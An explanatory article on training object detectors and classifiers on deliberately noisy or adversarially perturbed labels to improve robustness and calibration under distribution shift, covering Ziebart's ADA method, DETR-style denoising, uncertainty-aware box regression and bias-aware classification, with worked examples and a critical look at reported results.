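# Training predictors on deliberately noisy data to make them cautious in unfamiliar environments

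## Why predictors stay confident on unfamiliar inputs, and what noisy training is meant to change

Noisy training is a family of machine learning methods in which developers deliberately disturb the examples used to train a predictor. A predictor is a model that maps an input, such as a camera image, to an output, such as a label, a box around an object or a probability. Some developers add noise so that the predictor stays accurate when images are blurred or dark. Others have the more ambitious aim of making it less confident when conditions differ from those it trained on. The noise may be random, or it may be an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an input or label that an algorithm chooses, within set limits, to raise the predictor's error as much as possible.

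Brian Ziebart, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, described training predictors on noisy data in a 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research. *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (Davey, 2018) quotes him as saying, "We're synthesizing more noise into the data set in our training procedure." Davey then adds that this noise trains systems to be cautious when they make predictions in new environments. The claim about caution, which is at issue here, is Davey's interpretation and is not in the quotation from Ziebart.

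Ziebart's grant, *Towards Safer Inductive Learning*, came from a 2015 Future of Life Institute programme that gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. In his project summary, printed in the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Ziebart wrote that people readily answer "I don't know" but statistical models do not. When a question comes from a situation unlike past experience, he wrote, these models tend to become more certain, whereas a person would become less so. He proposed to consider the worst possible data consistent with everything observed so far, and to build predictors that could cope with it.

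Davey illustrated the problem with a hypothetical image detector that recognises objects 80% of the time by day but 40% on a rainy night. Davey also noted that Ziebart's research had so far been limited to training settings, so the interview contains no report of a car or robot behaving more carefully.

The claim holds only if noise in the training data changes the predictor, the changed predictor is less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and the system that uses it acts more carefully when confidence is low. Researchers can test each condition separately by comparing predictors trained with and without noise, recording confidence on new kinds of input, and observing what a vehicle does with the predictions. Davey cited one result, a performance gain of over 16% on an object detection task against the best rival method of data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples to the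 training set). This is evidence that the predictor changed, but it doesn't measure the predictor's confidence or how a vehicle drives.

### Confidence, calibration and overlapping boxes

Confidence is the probability that a predictor assigns to its own answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that turn out to be right. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a model that reads eye scans. If the model were well calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease would show a diseased retina. The probability matters even when it doesn't change the label, because a doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, though the model would label neither as diseased.

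Suppose an object detector makes 100 detections, each with confidence 0.9, and 60 of them are right. Its accuracy on this group is 0.60, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30. The detector is overconfident. Suppose it makes another 100 detections with confidence 0.6, of which 55 are right, a gap of 0.05. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps, weighting each group by its size:

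ECE = Σⱼ (|Bⱼ| / N) × |acc(Bⱼ) − conf(Bⱼ)|

Here Bⱼ is a group of predictions with similar confidence, |Bⱼ| is the number of predictions in it, N is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and mean confidence. For the two groups above, ECE is half of 0.30 plus half of 0.05, or 0.175. ECE applies only to the data used to compute it, so a detector with an ECE near zero on daytime images may have a large one at night.

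Detectors also have to mark where each object lies in an image, using a rectangle called a bounding box. Researchers compare two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a man stands half hidden behind a car door. One annotator draws a box around the visible part of him, 50 pixels wide and 60 tall. Another includes his hidden legs and draws a box 50 wide and 100 tall. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. Ziebart trained his detectors to reach at least 70% overlap with people's boxes. If that overlap means IoU, a detector that copied one of these annotators perfectly would fall short of that target when judged against the other.

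The usual overall score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding objects without false alarms and is averaged over object classes. A detection counts as correct only if its label is right and its IoU with the true box meets a set threshold. The score depends on how the detector's confidences rank its detections, not on the confidence values themselves. If a detector halved every confidence, its mAP would stay the same but its calibration would change a great deal. A gain in mAP is therefore not evidence that the detector's confidences are better calibrated.

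### Ambiguous data and missing data

The half-hidden man is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous data. Ziebart told Davey that ten people asked to draw a box around the man would probably draw ten different boxes. Hiring another thousand people would not produce agreement, because the image does not show the hidden half of his body.

A detector trained only on daytime images has a different problem at night because it lacks relevant training data. The night image may be perfectly clear to a person, and a few thousand labelled night images would fix the problem. This is epistemic uncertainty, which Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, describe as the result of incomplete knowledge.

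Davey's account moves directly from one kind of uncertainty to the other. A detector trained on contradictory boxes can learn to spread its probability over several boxes when an image is ambiguous. In a new environment, the uncertainty comes from missing data. A detector could learn exactly how annotators disagree about daytime pedestrians and still be confidently wrong about a shape on a wet road at night. It is a hypothesis that learning to be cautious about ambiguous images also makes a detector cautious in new environments, and whether it is true is the most interesting question about noisy training.

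### Why confidence survives a change of conditions

Such a change is generally called distribution shift, a difference between the data a predictor trained on and the data it receives in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and then encounters snow in Boston. Ziebart's grant proposal addressed a narrower case, covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not. For example, pedestrians look different in snow but are still pedestrians. A corruption is a degradation of the image that no adversary chose, such as blur, fog, snow or sensor noise. Any input unlike those in the training data, whatever the cause, is called out-of-distribution.

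Li and Hoiem trained a classifier to recognise gender from photographs of people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on younger and older people. This was a mild shift, since the new photographs were also ordinary, correctly labelled pictures of faces. Yet when the classifier gave an answer with 99% confidence, it was 12 times more likely to be wrong on the unfamiliar ages than on the familiar ones. Li and Hoiem's explanation is that training penalises wrong probabilities only at the training inputs, so elsewhere the predictor's output is whatever the fitted function happens to produce.

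The form of the output is also part of the problem. A standard classifier computes a score for each class and passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. Rudner and Toner observe that a classifier that reads handwritten zip codes must still divide all its probability among the ten digits when the image shows a squashed bug. Developers could add an eleventh class for "none of the above", but they seldom have data that represents everything that might belong in it.

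Neither point explains why confidence on a strange input should be high rather than low. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a proof for one large class of networks, those whose units apply the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

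Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. In that final region the score of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ holds the weights for the class, aₖ is a constant, and ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is the rate at which the score grows with α. The class with the highest rate eventually leads the others by a margin that grows linearly with α, and softmax turns that growing margin into a confidence that approaches 1. The argument fails only if two classes have identical weights in the final region, or along the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate.

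Suppose there are two classes, and the score of one exceeds the other's by 0.5α. The network's confidence in that class rises quickly, from 0.62 at α = 1 to 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20, although it has learned nothing new about the more distant inputs. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all the scores by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, the confidence at α = 20 drops to 0.993, but this only doubles the distance at which the network reaches any given confidence.

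The theorem severely limits what noisy training can achieve, at least in theory. It holds for almost any setting of the weights, whatever data produced them, so no amount of noise in the training set can make an ordinary ReLU network give low-confidence predictions in every region far from the training data. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could do that, and they proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, has this property. Each class score in such a network is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all of the examples, the bumps vanish and every class receives nearly equal probability. More recent designs get a similar result by attaching a model of data density to the network. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a similar theorem, which shows that the evidence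 behind a prediction falls to zero as the input moves away from the training data.

It is less clear how much the theorem matters in practice, because real inputs do not grow without limit. Pixels have minimum and maximum values, so Hein and colleagues note that their result does not directly apply to images. To test how far from ordinary inputs the effect appears, they took images of random noise and found the smallest factor by which each had to be multiplied before an ordinarily trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the multiplied images were no longer valid, but when the researchers forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7%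 of the images. In a different field, *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) reports that forecasts can settle into their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the observed time points.

There is also evidence that predictors can become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, which is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For ten equally common classes, that guess would be a probability of 0.1 for each, the least confident prediction a classifier can make. This finding challenges the common belief that networks behave erratically on out-of-distribution inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of the extrapolation theorems,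 which concern ReLU networks in particular.

Measurements by Hein and colleagues suggest that both sides are partly right. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on familiar test photographs, 0.800 on pictures of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed noise. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images but stayed far above 0.1, the appropriate figure for a picture that belongs to none of the ten classes. So a proof about infinity does not mean that noisy training must fail on images, and there is plenty of excess confidence within the range of valid images for it to remove.

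### Accuracy, truthful confidence and careful action

Writers on this subject often use "robust" for any improvement under changed conditions. In the narrow sense, robustness means keeping accuracy when inputs or conditions change, and a predictor can have it without being calibrated. Davey's illustrative detector is right 40% of the time on a rainy night. If noisy training raised this to 60% and the detector's average confidence on those nights were 0.9, it would be much more robust, but its confidence would still exceed its accuracy by 0.30.

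Calibration can improve with no gain in accuracy at all. Temperature scaling, as Li and Hoiem note, leaves the order of the class scores untouched, so the predictor gives the same labels and makes the same mistakes. Imagine that somebody lowered the original detector's confidence on rainy nights to 0.4. It would then be truthful about its performance, and it would miss just as many pedestrians as before. (In practice developers choose the temperature on data like the training data, so nothing guarantees that the right value by day is also right at night.)

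Caution is a property of the whole system. It means choosing a safer action because the prediction is uncertain, or declining to predict (abstention). Davey's example is a car that slows down, observes what other cars do and steers safely around an unknown object, since there is no time to ask a human. But if the car's planning software takes only the most likely label from a well-calibrated detector and discards the probability, the car will drive at the same speed whether the detector's confidence is 0.4 or 0.99. The system needs a rule, such as a confidence threshold, that makes the car slow down when confidence is low, and training the detector on noisy data does not provide one. Thomas Dietterich, who held a grant in the same 2015 programme, placed caution in the part of the system that chooses actions. His summary for the Future of Life Institute proposed algorithms that first make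 sure their actions avoid unsafe outcomes and only then pursue the most useful outcome.

### Where the noise enters

Each training example for a classifier has an input and a label. Noise can go in either or both, and what the predictor learns depends on where it goes.

Developers can alter the input and keep the label. For example, they can add speckle to a photograph of a dog, or let an adversary choose the speckle, and still label it a dog. This trains the predictor to be robust, meaning that it gives the same answer despite the change. It doesn't train the predictor to be less confident unless the noise is so heavy that dogs and cats become hard to tell apart.

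Developers can also add examples whose correct answer is "unsure", such as an image of pure static with a target probability of 0.1 for each of ten classes. This addresses missing data directly, because training then penalises high confidence on inputs that resemble none of the real data. But the penalty applies only to static, so it may not make the predictor cautious about a foggy street, which looks very different.

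Developers can also keep the input and alter the label. Suppose that seven out of ten annotators call a dim shape a pedestrian and three call it a signpost. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the stated label. If p is the probability the predictor gives to "pedestrian", its average loss on this image is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = 0.7. For images like this one, mixed labels therefore push confidence down to the level of agreement among the annotators. Bounding boxes are labels too, and in Ziebart's adversarial approach, an opponent inside the training procedure can supply the disagreement about them instead of people.

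## Noise on the labels: bounding boxes perturbed by an adversary

Developers often enlarge a detector's training set by shifting or resizing the boxes that annotators drew, and they choose how far to shift them mostly by habit. *ADA* (Behpour, Kitani and Ziebart, 2017) presents adversarial data augmentation, which instead calculates which perturbed boxes are hardest for the detector to predict and trains the detector on those. Davey cited this method's performance gain in the interview with Ziebart.

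They had good reason to doubt the annotators' boxes. During the construction of the 2012 edition of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, checkers rejected 37.8% of the proposed boxes. Ordinary training ignores such disagreement. It gives the recorded box (the "true" box) a probability of 1 and every other box a probability of 0. Random shifts spread some of this probability over nearby boxes. ADA assumes the worst, namely that an opponent has spread the probability so as to raise the detector's expected error as far as possible. In symbols, it solves

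min over f, max over P, of E[ℓ(y′, y)], subject to E_P[φ(y, x)] = E_data[φ(y, x)]

Here x is an image, y′ is a box drawn from the predictor's distribution f, and y is a box drawn from the adversary's distribution P. The loss ℓ measures how much the two boxes differ, and φ lists features of the image region inside a box. The constraint requires the adversary's boxes to have, on average, the same features as the true boxes. Without it, the adversary could label a patch of sky as a pedestrian.

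### From candidate boxes to a trained detector

An image contains too many possible boxes to consider them all, so ADA first runs EdgeBox, an existing algorithm that proposes a limited number of candidates. It then passes the contents of each candidate through VGG16, an image-recognition network, and records 4,096 numbers from one of the last layers as the features φ. Two boxes that show most of a duck have similar features, while a box of empty water has very different ones.

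The loss between two boxes is 1 − IoU, so a smaller overlap means a larger loss. Behpour and colleagues also use an all-or-nothing version, in which the loss is 0 if the IoU reaches a threshold such as 0.7 and 1 otherwise.

The constraint on the features applies to the training set as a whole, so it ties the games for all the images together. Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique, loosen the tie. ADA gives each feature a weight, collects the weights in a vector θ, and adjusts the adversary's payoff for each box according to how its features differ from those of the true box y*:

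G(y′, y) = ℓ(y′, y) + θ·(φ(y, x) − φ(y*, x))

G is the payoff matrix for one image, with a row for each box the predictor could choose and a column for each box the adversary could choose. The predictor minimizes the payoff and the adversary maximizes it. The games for different images now affect one another only through their shared θ.

For a fixed θ, each game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of distributions such that neither player can gain by changing only its own. ADA finds this equilibrium by solving two linear programs. The predictor's program minimises a number v, subject to the expected payoff being at most v whichever box the adversary picks. The adversary's program maximises v, subject to the expected payoff being at least v whichever box the predictor picks. Both programs have the same optimal v.

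A matrix over all the candidates would take a lot of computation to build, so ADA builds a smaller one by constraint generation. Both players start with only the box that scores highest under θ. The algorithm solves this game, searches all the candidates for the adversary's best reply, adds that box to the matrix and solves again. It then does the same for the predictor. When no new box improves either player's result, the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full one. This saves computation because most boxes have zero probability at the equilibrium.

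ADA then updates θ. The gradient is the average features of the adversary's boxes minus the average features of the true boxes. If the adversary's boxes contain too much sky, the update increases the penalty for sky. Training ends when the two averages match. The problem is convex in θ, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

### A game with three boxes

The two boxes around the half-hidden man, A without his legs and B with them, have an IoU of 0.6, so the loss between them is 0.4. Let box C surround a litter bin and overlap neither, so that its loss to both is 1. Suppose that A and B have no feature penalty and C has a penalty of c. The payoffs are then:

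| | Adversary picks A | Adversary picks B | Adversary picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor picks A | 0 | 0.4 | 1 − c |
| Predictor picks B | 0.4 | 0 | 1 − c |
| Predictor picks C | 1 | 1 | −c |

In the first case, c = 1.2. If the predictor always picked A, the adversary would always pick B and the loss would be 0.4. If the predictor splits its probability evenly between A and B, the expected loss is 0.2 whether the adversary picks A or B. Picking C, the litter bin, would give the adversary only 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it never does. At the equilibrium, both players split evenly between A and B.

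Constraint generation reaches this result without adding C to the matrix. Suppose both players start with A. The adversary's best reply is B, which raises the payoff to 0.4, and the predictor's best reply to B is also B. With A and B available to both players, the value is 0.2, and neither player can do better by using C.

Now let c = 0.6. If the predictor splits evenly between A and B, the adversary gets 0.4 by picking the litter bin, C, twice what it would get from A or B. The predictor therefore has to give C some probability. Let its probabilities be a for each of A and B, and b for C. The adversary's payoff is 0.4a + b if it picks A or B, and 0.8a − 0.6b if it picks C. The predictor does best when these are equal, which requires a = 4b. Since 2a + b = 1, its probabilities are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the value of the game rises to 2.6/9, or about 0.289. The adversary's own probabilities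 are 5/18, 5/18 and 4/9, so the litter bin becomes its most frequent choice.

The adversary puts too much probability on C, the box that includes the litter bin, to satisfy the constraint. If A and B have the same features as the true box, the adversary's average features differ from the true ones by 4/9 of the difference between C and the true box. The update to θ counters this difference by raising the penalty on C. Once the penalty passes 0.8, the adversary gains nothing from C and stops using it.

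In this game, the predictor chooses its probabilities to hedge against an opponent, not to estimate how often each box is right. If nine annotators in ten included the man's legs, a well-calibrated predictor would give B a probability of 0.9. But the predictor in this game gives A and B one half each, as long as their penalties are equal.

The game can also produce complete certainty. The loss never exceeds 1, so if θ scores one box more than 1 above every other, the adversary does worse by picking any other box, and both players put probability 1 on the top-scoring one, which softmax never does at a finite gap between scores. The game does not guarantee caution on unfamiliar images.

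ADA makes little use of the probabilities in any case. For a new image, it solves a similar game without a true box. Leaving out the term containing y* does not change the equilibrium, because that term adds the same amount to every entry in the matrix. ADA then outputs only the predictor's most probable box, so a user cannot tell whether its probability was 0.5 or 1.

### Where the 16% comes from

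*ADA* (2017) reports results on ten ImageNet classes and the twenty classes of VOC2007, a smaller standard collection. The strongest competing method is a structured support vector machine (SSVM), which uses the same image features and learns weights that score the true box above every other box, by a margin that grows with the loss between the two boxes. In some tests the detector is given the object's class and predicts only its location, while in the joint test it predicts both.

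| Test | IoU above | ADA | SSVM | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, location, SSVM without augmentation | 0.5 | 94.2 | 77.7 | 16.5 |
| ImageNet, location, SSVM with the best number of boxes per image | 0.5 | 94.2 | 83.8 | 10.4 |
| ImageNet, location, SSVM without augmentation | 0.7 | 62.3 | 47.8 | 14.5 |
| ImageNet, location, SSVM with the best overlap filter | 0.7 | 62.3 | 55.7 | 6.6 |
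| ImageNet, location and class | 0.7 | 55.1 | 39.3 | 15.8 |
| VOC2007, VGG16 features | 0.5 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 1.8 |
| VOC2007, ResNet101 features | 0.5 | 71.3 | 66.5 | 4.8 |
| VOC2007, AlexNet features | 0.5 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 9.4 |

The 2017 abstract claims a gain on ImageNet of "over 16% compared to the best performing data augmentation method". The only gap in the table larger than 16 points is with a baseline that used no augmentation. With the best augmentation that Behpour and colleagues tried, the SSVM trailed the adversarial method in the location tests by 10.4 points at the looser threshold and 6.6 at the stricter one. Each gap is a relative gain of about 12% for the adversarial method.

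The joint test, in which ADA beat the SSVM by 15.8 points, comes closest to supporting the claim. Behpour and colleagues state that the baselines in this test used the best augmentation scheme from the location tests, but the scores leave some doubt about this. Having to name the class as well as find the object lowered ADA's score by 7.2 points, from 62.3 to 55.1. The SSVM's score of 39.3 is 16.4 points below its location score with augmentation but only 8.5 below its location score without it, a drop much closer to ADA's. Either the augmented boxes made classes harder to recognise, or the joint test used the baseline without augmentation.

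*ADA* (Behpour, Kitani and Ziebart, 2019), the published version, more modestly claims in its abstract improvements of "about 16%, 5%, and 2%" on ImageNet, VOC and COCO (a large collection of everyday scenes), again compared with the best augmentation methods. "About 16%" fits the 15.8 points of the joint test. Davey's "over 16%" comes from the 2017 version and describes the most favourable of the three collections.

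On VOC2007, the gain depends heavily on the class. With VGG16 features, ADA is ahead on 14 of the 20 classes, by as much as 17.2 points on boats, and behind on six, including horses and televisions. Much of the larger gain with AlexNet comes from one odd result. ADA scores 69.5 on potted plants with AlexNet features, but only 30.2 with VGG16 and 36.6 with ResNet101, both stronger networks.

The ImageNet test sets also appear to be small. Behpour and colleagues give the number of test images for VOC2007 (4,952) but not for ImageNet. In the test without augmentation, the three methods score 89.1, 70.9 and 40.0 on cats, which would match 49, 39 and 22 correct answers out of 55. The aeroplane scores of 92, 84 and 90 would fit a set of 50. If the aeroplane set does have 50 images, ADA's lead there in the joint test, 46 to 42, is a difference of two images. The lead on cats is too large to be luck,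 and so is the average lead over ten classes, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain. These simple fractions also suggest that the scores, though labelled mAP, are the share of images in which the method found the object.

ADA and its rivals all used a frozen image-recognition network and trained only the weights in θ, one for each feature. The experiments therefore show that adversarial boxes help to fit a simple scoring rule on top of a fixed network, but not how they would affect a detector that learns its own features. Such detectors were already common. He, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Bounding Box Regression with Uncertainty for Accurate Object Detection*, report 68.7 mAP on VOC2007 for an ordinary Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, built on VGG16. That is slightly above the 67.9 that ADA reached with the same network, and it required no adversary.

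Adding noisy boxes helped only up to a point when Behpour and colleagues augmented the SSVM by treating extra EdgeBox candidates as true boxes. Its score rose from 77.6 with one box per image to 83.8 with six, then fell to 75.3 with twelve. Using only candidates that overlapped the true box by at least 70% raised the stricter score from 47.8 without augmentation to 55.7, but a threshold of 80% gave only 46.6. Poorly chosen boxes can therefore lower the score, and the best argument for ADA is that it chooses them automatically.

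Behpour and colleagues did not measure caution. They hypothesized that worst-case training would make the predictor "resilient to large perturbations it might encounter at test time", but they tested it on photographs from the same collections as the training images. They reported no confidences, calibration errors, or results in new conditions such as night or snow. ADA's adversary moves only the boxes and leaves the training images unchanged, so the detector never trains on unfamiliar scenes or learns to be unsure about them.

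### Disturbed boxes as inputs

Many current detectors in the DETR (detection transformer) family also train on disturbed boxes, but they do so to speed up learning. A DETR-type detector starts with a set of queries, each in effect a guess about where an object might be. A network called the decoder refines each query into a box and a class. During training, a matching algorithm pairs every true object with one prediction, and the loss pulls that prediction towards the object.

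Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *DN-DETR* that the pairings between queries and objects are unstable early in training. A query may match a dog in one pass over the data and a bicycle in the next, so it receives contradictory corrections. They saw this as one reason the original DETR needed 500 passes over the COCO images, compared with 12 for the original Faster R-CNN.

Their remedy was to disturb the true boxes, feed them to the decoder as extra queries, and train it to return the original boxes. Each disturbed box comes from a known object, so these queries need no matching. The noise is random and fairly mild. With Li and colleagues' settings, the centre of a box 50 pixels wide and 100 tall moves by less than 10 pixels sideways and less than 20 vertically, while its width varies between 30 and 70 pixels and its height between 60 and 140. They also switched 20% of the class labels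 to wrong ones, which the decoder had to correct.

An attention mask prevents the ordinary queries from attending to the disturbed ones, which would reveal the answers. Without the mask, the detector's average precision (AP) on COCO fell from 43.4 to 24.0. This score averages over a range of IoU thresholds, so it is stricter than the VOC2007 figures. With the mask and five disturbed copies of each object, AP rose to 44.1, compared with 42.2 without denoising, and the detector matched the older result in half as many training passes. Li and colleagues also added disturbed boxes to Faster R-CNN, which doesn't use one-to-one matching, and gained only 0.5 points. This suggests that the benefit in DETR comes much more from avoiding unstable matches than from the noise itself.

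ADA perturbs the target box, so the predictor may have to spread its probability over several boxes. Denoising instead perturbs a box in the input and keeps the clean box as the target. The loss is lowest when the decoder confidently returns the annotator's box, so the noise doesn't train it to express uncertainty. Developers remove the perturbed queries after training, so, as *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) points out, they add no computation at inference.

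*DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) came closer to training a detector to be cautious. It observed that a detector trained on slightly perturbed boxes learns to find a nearby object but not to predict "no object" when there isn't one. It therefore adds noise to two copies of each true box, and trains the decoder to recover the true box from the less noisy copy and to predict "no object" for the noisier one. In one example photograph, a detector trained with plain denoising drew three boxes around the same boy, and one trained with the new method drew one. DINO reached 49.4 AP after 12 training epochs, partly because of other design changes. The training is still narrow, because "no object" is a definite prediction about a badly placed box in a familiar kind of photograph, and a detector can make it with great confidence.

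Recent work has kept the technique and varied the noise. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) compares several types of noise for tilted boxes in aerial pictures. Noise on position and size worked best, with an AP of 76.14 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Rotation alone gave too little variety, and combining it with the other changes moved boxes too far from the object. Without noise, the method fails because the same box appears once as an object and once as background. *S23DR 2026* (2026) applies paired noise to the edges of three-dimensional wireframes, with one copy disturbed by up to 0.4 and the other by up to 0.8. *Difficulty-Aware Label-Guided Denoising for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) adapts the noise to how hard each object is to detect. *PQR3D* (2026), a multi-camera detector, still uses a mask to separate the disturbed queries from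 the ordinary ones.

*Cross-Level Sensor Fusion with Object Lists via Transformer for 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses noise for a purpose closer to the one in Davey's account. Both in training and in use, its detector receives a list of objects from another source, and such lists contain errors. Training on boxes with many levels of noise keeps the detector from relying too heavily on nearly perfect ones. This makes it more robust to faulty input but doesn't require it to report any uncertainty.

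Accuracy in this family of detectors has continued to rise. *RT-DETRv4* (2025) reports 57.0 AP on COCO at real-time speed, and *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 60. *RF-DETR* also observes that detectors able to search for any named object perform impressively on COCO but often fail on real-world datasets with classes that were rare in their training, so unfamiliar inputs evidently remain a problem.

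### Boxes that come with a margin of error

A detector can also learn to report how unsure it is about a box. He and colleagues had theirs predict two numbers for each edge, a position x_e and a standard deviation σ. If x_g is the position that the annotator recorded, the loss for the edge is, apart from a constant,

L = (x_g − x_e)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A large σ reduces the penalty for a misplaced edge, but it also increases the logarithmic term in the loss. For an error of e pixels, the loss is lowest when σ = |e|, so the detector does best when the σ it predicts matches the size of its errors.

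Suppose a training set contains many pictures like the one of the half-hidden man, and half the annotators put the bottom edge 60 pixels below the top of his head while the other half put it 100 pixels below. The average loss is lowest when the detector predicts 80 pixels with σ = 20. The annotators agree about the top edge, so σ for that edge can be close to zero. In this case, the detector learns from contradictory labels to report uncertainty about the edge that is in doubt.

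He and colleagues found that the loss also made boxes more accurate. On COCO, the AP of a VGG16 Faster R-CNN rose from 23.6 to 26.4 with no other change. It reached 29.1 when they also averaged neighbouring boxes, giving more weight to those with a small σ, and used a gentler rule for discarding duplicates. With a stronger detector, the AP rose from 38.6 to 40.4, mostly because boxes were placed more precisely. At an IoU threshold of 0.9 the score rose from 11.3 to 17.5, while at 0.5 it fell slightly, from 59.8 to 58.7. A class score is no substitute for σ. In one of their pictures, the detector gave one box around a train a score of 0.99 and another a score of 0.35, but the edges of the low-scoring box were more certain.

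The weakness of the method is that the detector learns σ without any ground truth for it, as *Labels Are Not Perfect* (2020) notes. *GLENet* (2022) identifies a related problem. If the training loss treats every recorded box as exact, the ideal solution has no error and a σ of zero. A large network can approach this solution by memorising its training boxes, and its predicted σ will then imply near-perfect precision.

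Both works respond by treating the recorded edge as uncertain too, with a standard deviation s of its own. The loss becomes

L = ((x_g − x_e)² + s²) / (2σ²) + log(σ/s)

and is lowest when σ² = e² + s². Even with a perfect fit to the training data, σ can't profitably fall below s. *Learning an Uncertainty-Aware Object Detector for Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses the same idea for laser scans of roads, with Laplace distributions in place of Gaussian ones.

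This formula describes exactly what random noise on box labels does. Suppose a developer kept the original loss but added fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the recorded edge at every training step. The average squared error would then be e² + s², and the detector would learn the same σ. Label noise therefore makes such a detector less certain, by an amount the developer chose. But if s is the same for every object, the noise adds as much doubt about a pedestrian in plain view as about one behind a car. The extra doubt is informative only if s reflects how ambiguous each object is, which is why *GLENet* estimates s from the data.

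Some newer detectors predict distributions mainly to improve accuracy. In *D-FINE*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced fixed box coordinates with probability distributions that the detector refines step by step, and reported up to 55.8 AP on COCO without extra training data. A distribution that helps to place a box's edge may not accurately reflect the uncertainty about where that edge is.

He and colleagues suggested that their variances could be useful to self-driving cars and robots. That would require σ to grow when the detector is shown something new. But the loss constrains σ only on the training images, so Li and Hoiem's explanation of overconfident classifiers also applies to σ.

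## Worst-case labels under a shift of inputs

ADA's adversary cannot make a detector less confident in fog or at night, because its game does not depend on how unusual an image is. An earlier method from Ziebart's group, the robust bias-aware classifier, is less confident on inputs that were rare in training but are common in use (Liu and Ziebart, 2014, *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*). Like ADA, it trains against an adversary whose labels must match the training data in certain averages, but this adversary tries to raise the loss on the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

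Liu and Ziebart assume covariate shift. They call the distribution of training inputs the source and the distribution of inputs in use the target. P_src(x) and P_trg(x) denote how common an input x is in each. They measure errors by log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, which is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A uniform guess between two classes always has a loss of 1 bit, while a classifier that gives the true label a probability of only 0.01 has a loss of 6.6 bits.

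### How the density ratio enters

If the classifier knew the adversary's label probabilities, its best reply under log loss would be to copy them. Its expected loss would then equal their entropy, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain label. The adversary therefore does best by choosing the probabilities with the highest entropy on the target inputs, and the classifier adopts the same ones. In symbols, they maximise

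−Σₓ P_trg(x) Σ_y P(y|x) log P(y|x), subject to Σₓ P_src(x) Σ_y P(y|x) f(x,y) = c

Here f lists features of an input and its label, and c holds their averages in the training data. One feature might be the brightness of an image if its label is "pedestrian" and zero otherwise.

Entropy counts in proportion to P_trg, and the constraint counts in proportion to P_src. Setting the derivative with respect to P(y|x) to zero gives

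P_trg(x) × (log P(y|x) + 1) = P_src(x) × θ·f(x,y) + λ(x)

where θ holds a weight for each feature and λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing by P_trg(x) leads to Liu and Ziebart's formula:

P(y|x) = exp(r(x) θ·f(x,y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x) θ·f(x,y′)), with r(x) = P_src(x) / P_trg(x)

This is a softmax in which the density ratio r(x) first multiplies every class score. Suppose two classes have scores that differ by 3. If the input is equally common in the training data and in use, r = 1 and the confidence is 0.95. If it is ten times rarer in the training data than in use, r = 0.1, the difference shrinks to 0.3 and the confidence is 0.57. If it never occurs in the training data, r = 0 and the confidence is 0.5. In effect, each input has its own temperature, 1/r(x), whereas ordinary temperature scaling uses one temperature for all inputs.

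The ratio can also overcome the growth in confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. If r(x) shrinks faster than the gap between class scores grows, their product tends to zero, and confidence far from the training data falls to that of a uniform guess.

The game also guarantees that, on average, the classifier performs at least as well on the target inputs as its predicted probabilities imply. Apart from sampling error, the real label probabilities satisfy the constraint, so the adversary could have chosen them. Because it chose the allowed probabilities that give the highest loss, the classifier's real average loss cannot exceed the entropy of its predictions. The classifier may still be overconfident on some inputs, and the guarantee holds only if the developer has the right target distribution.

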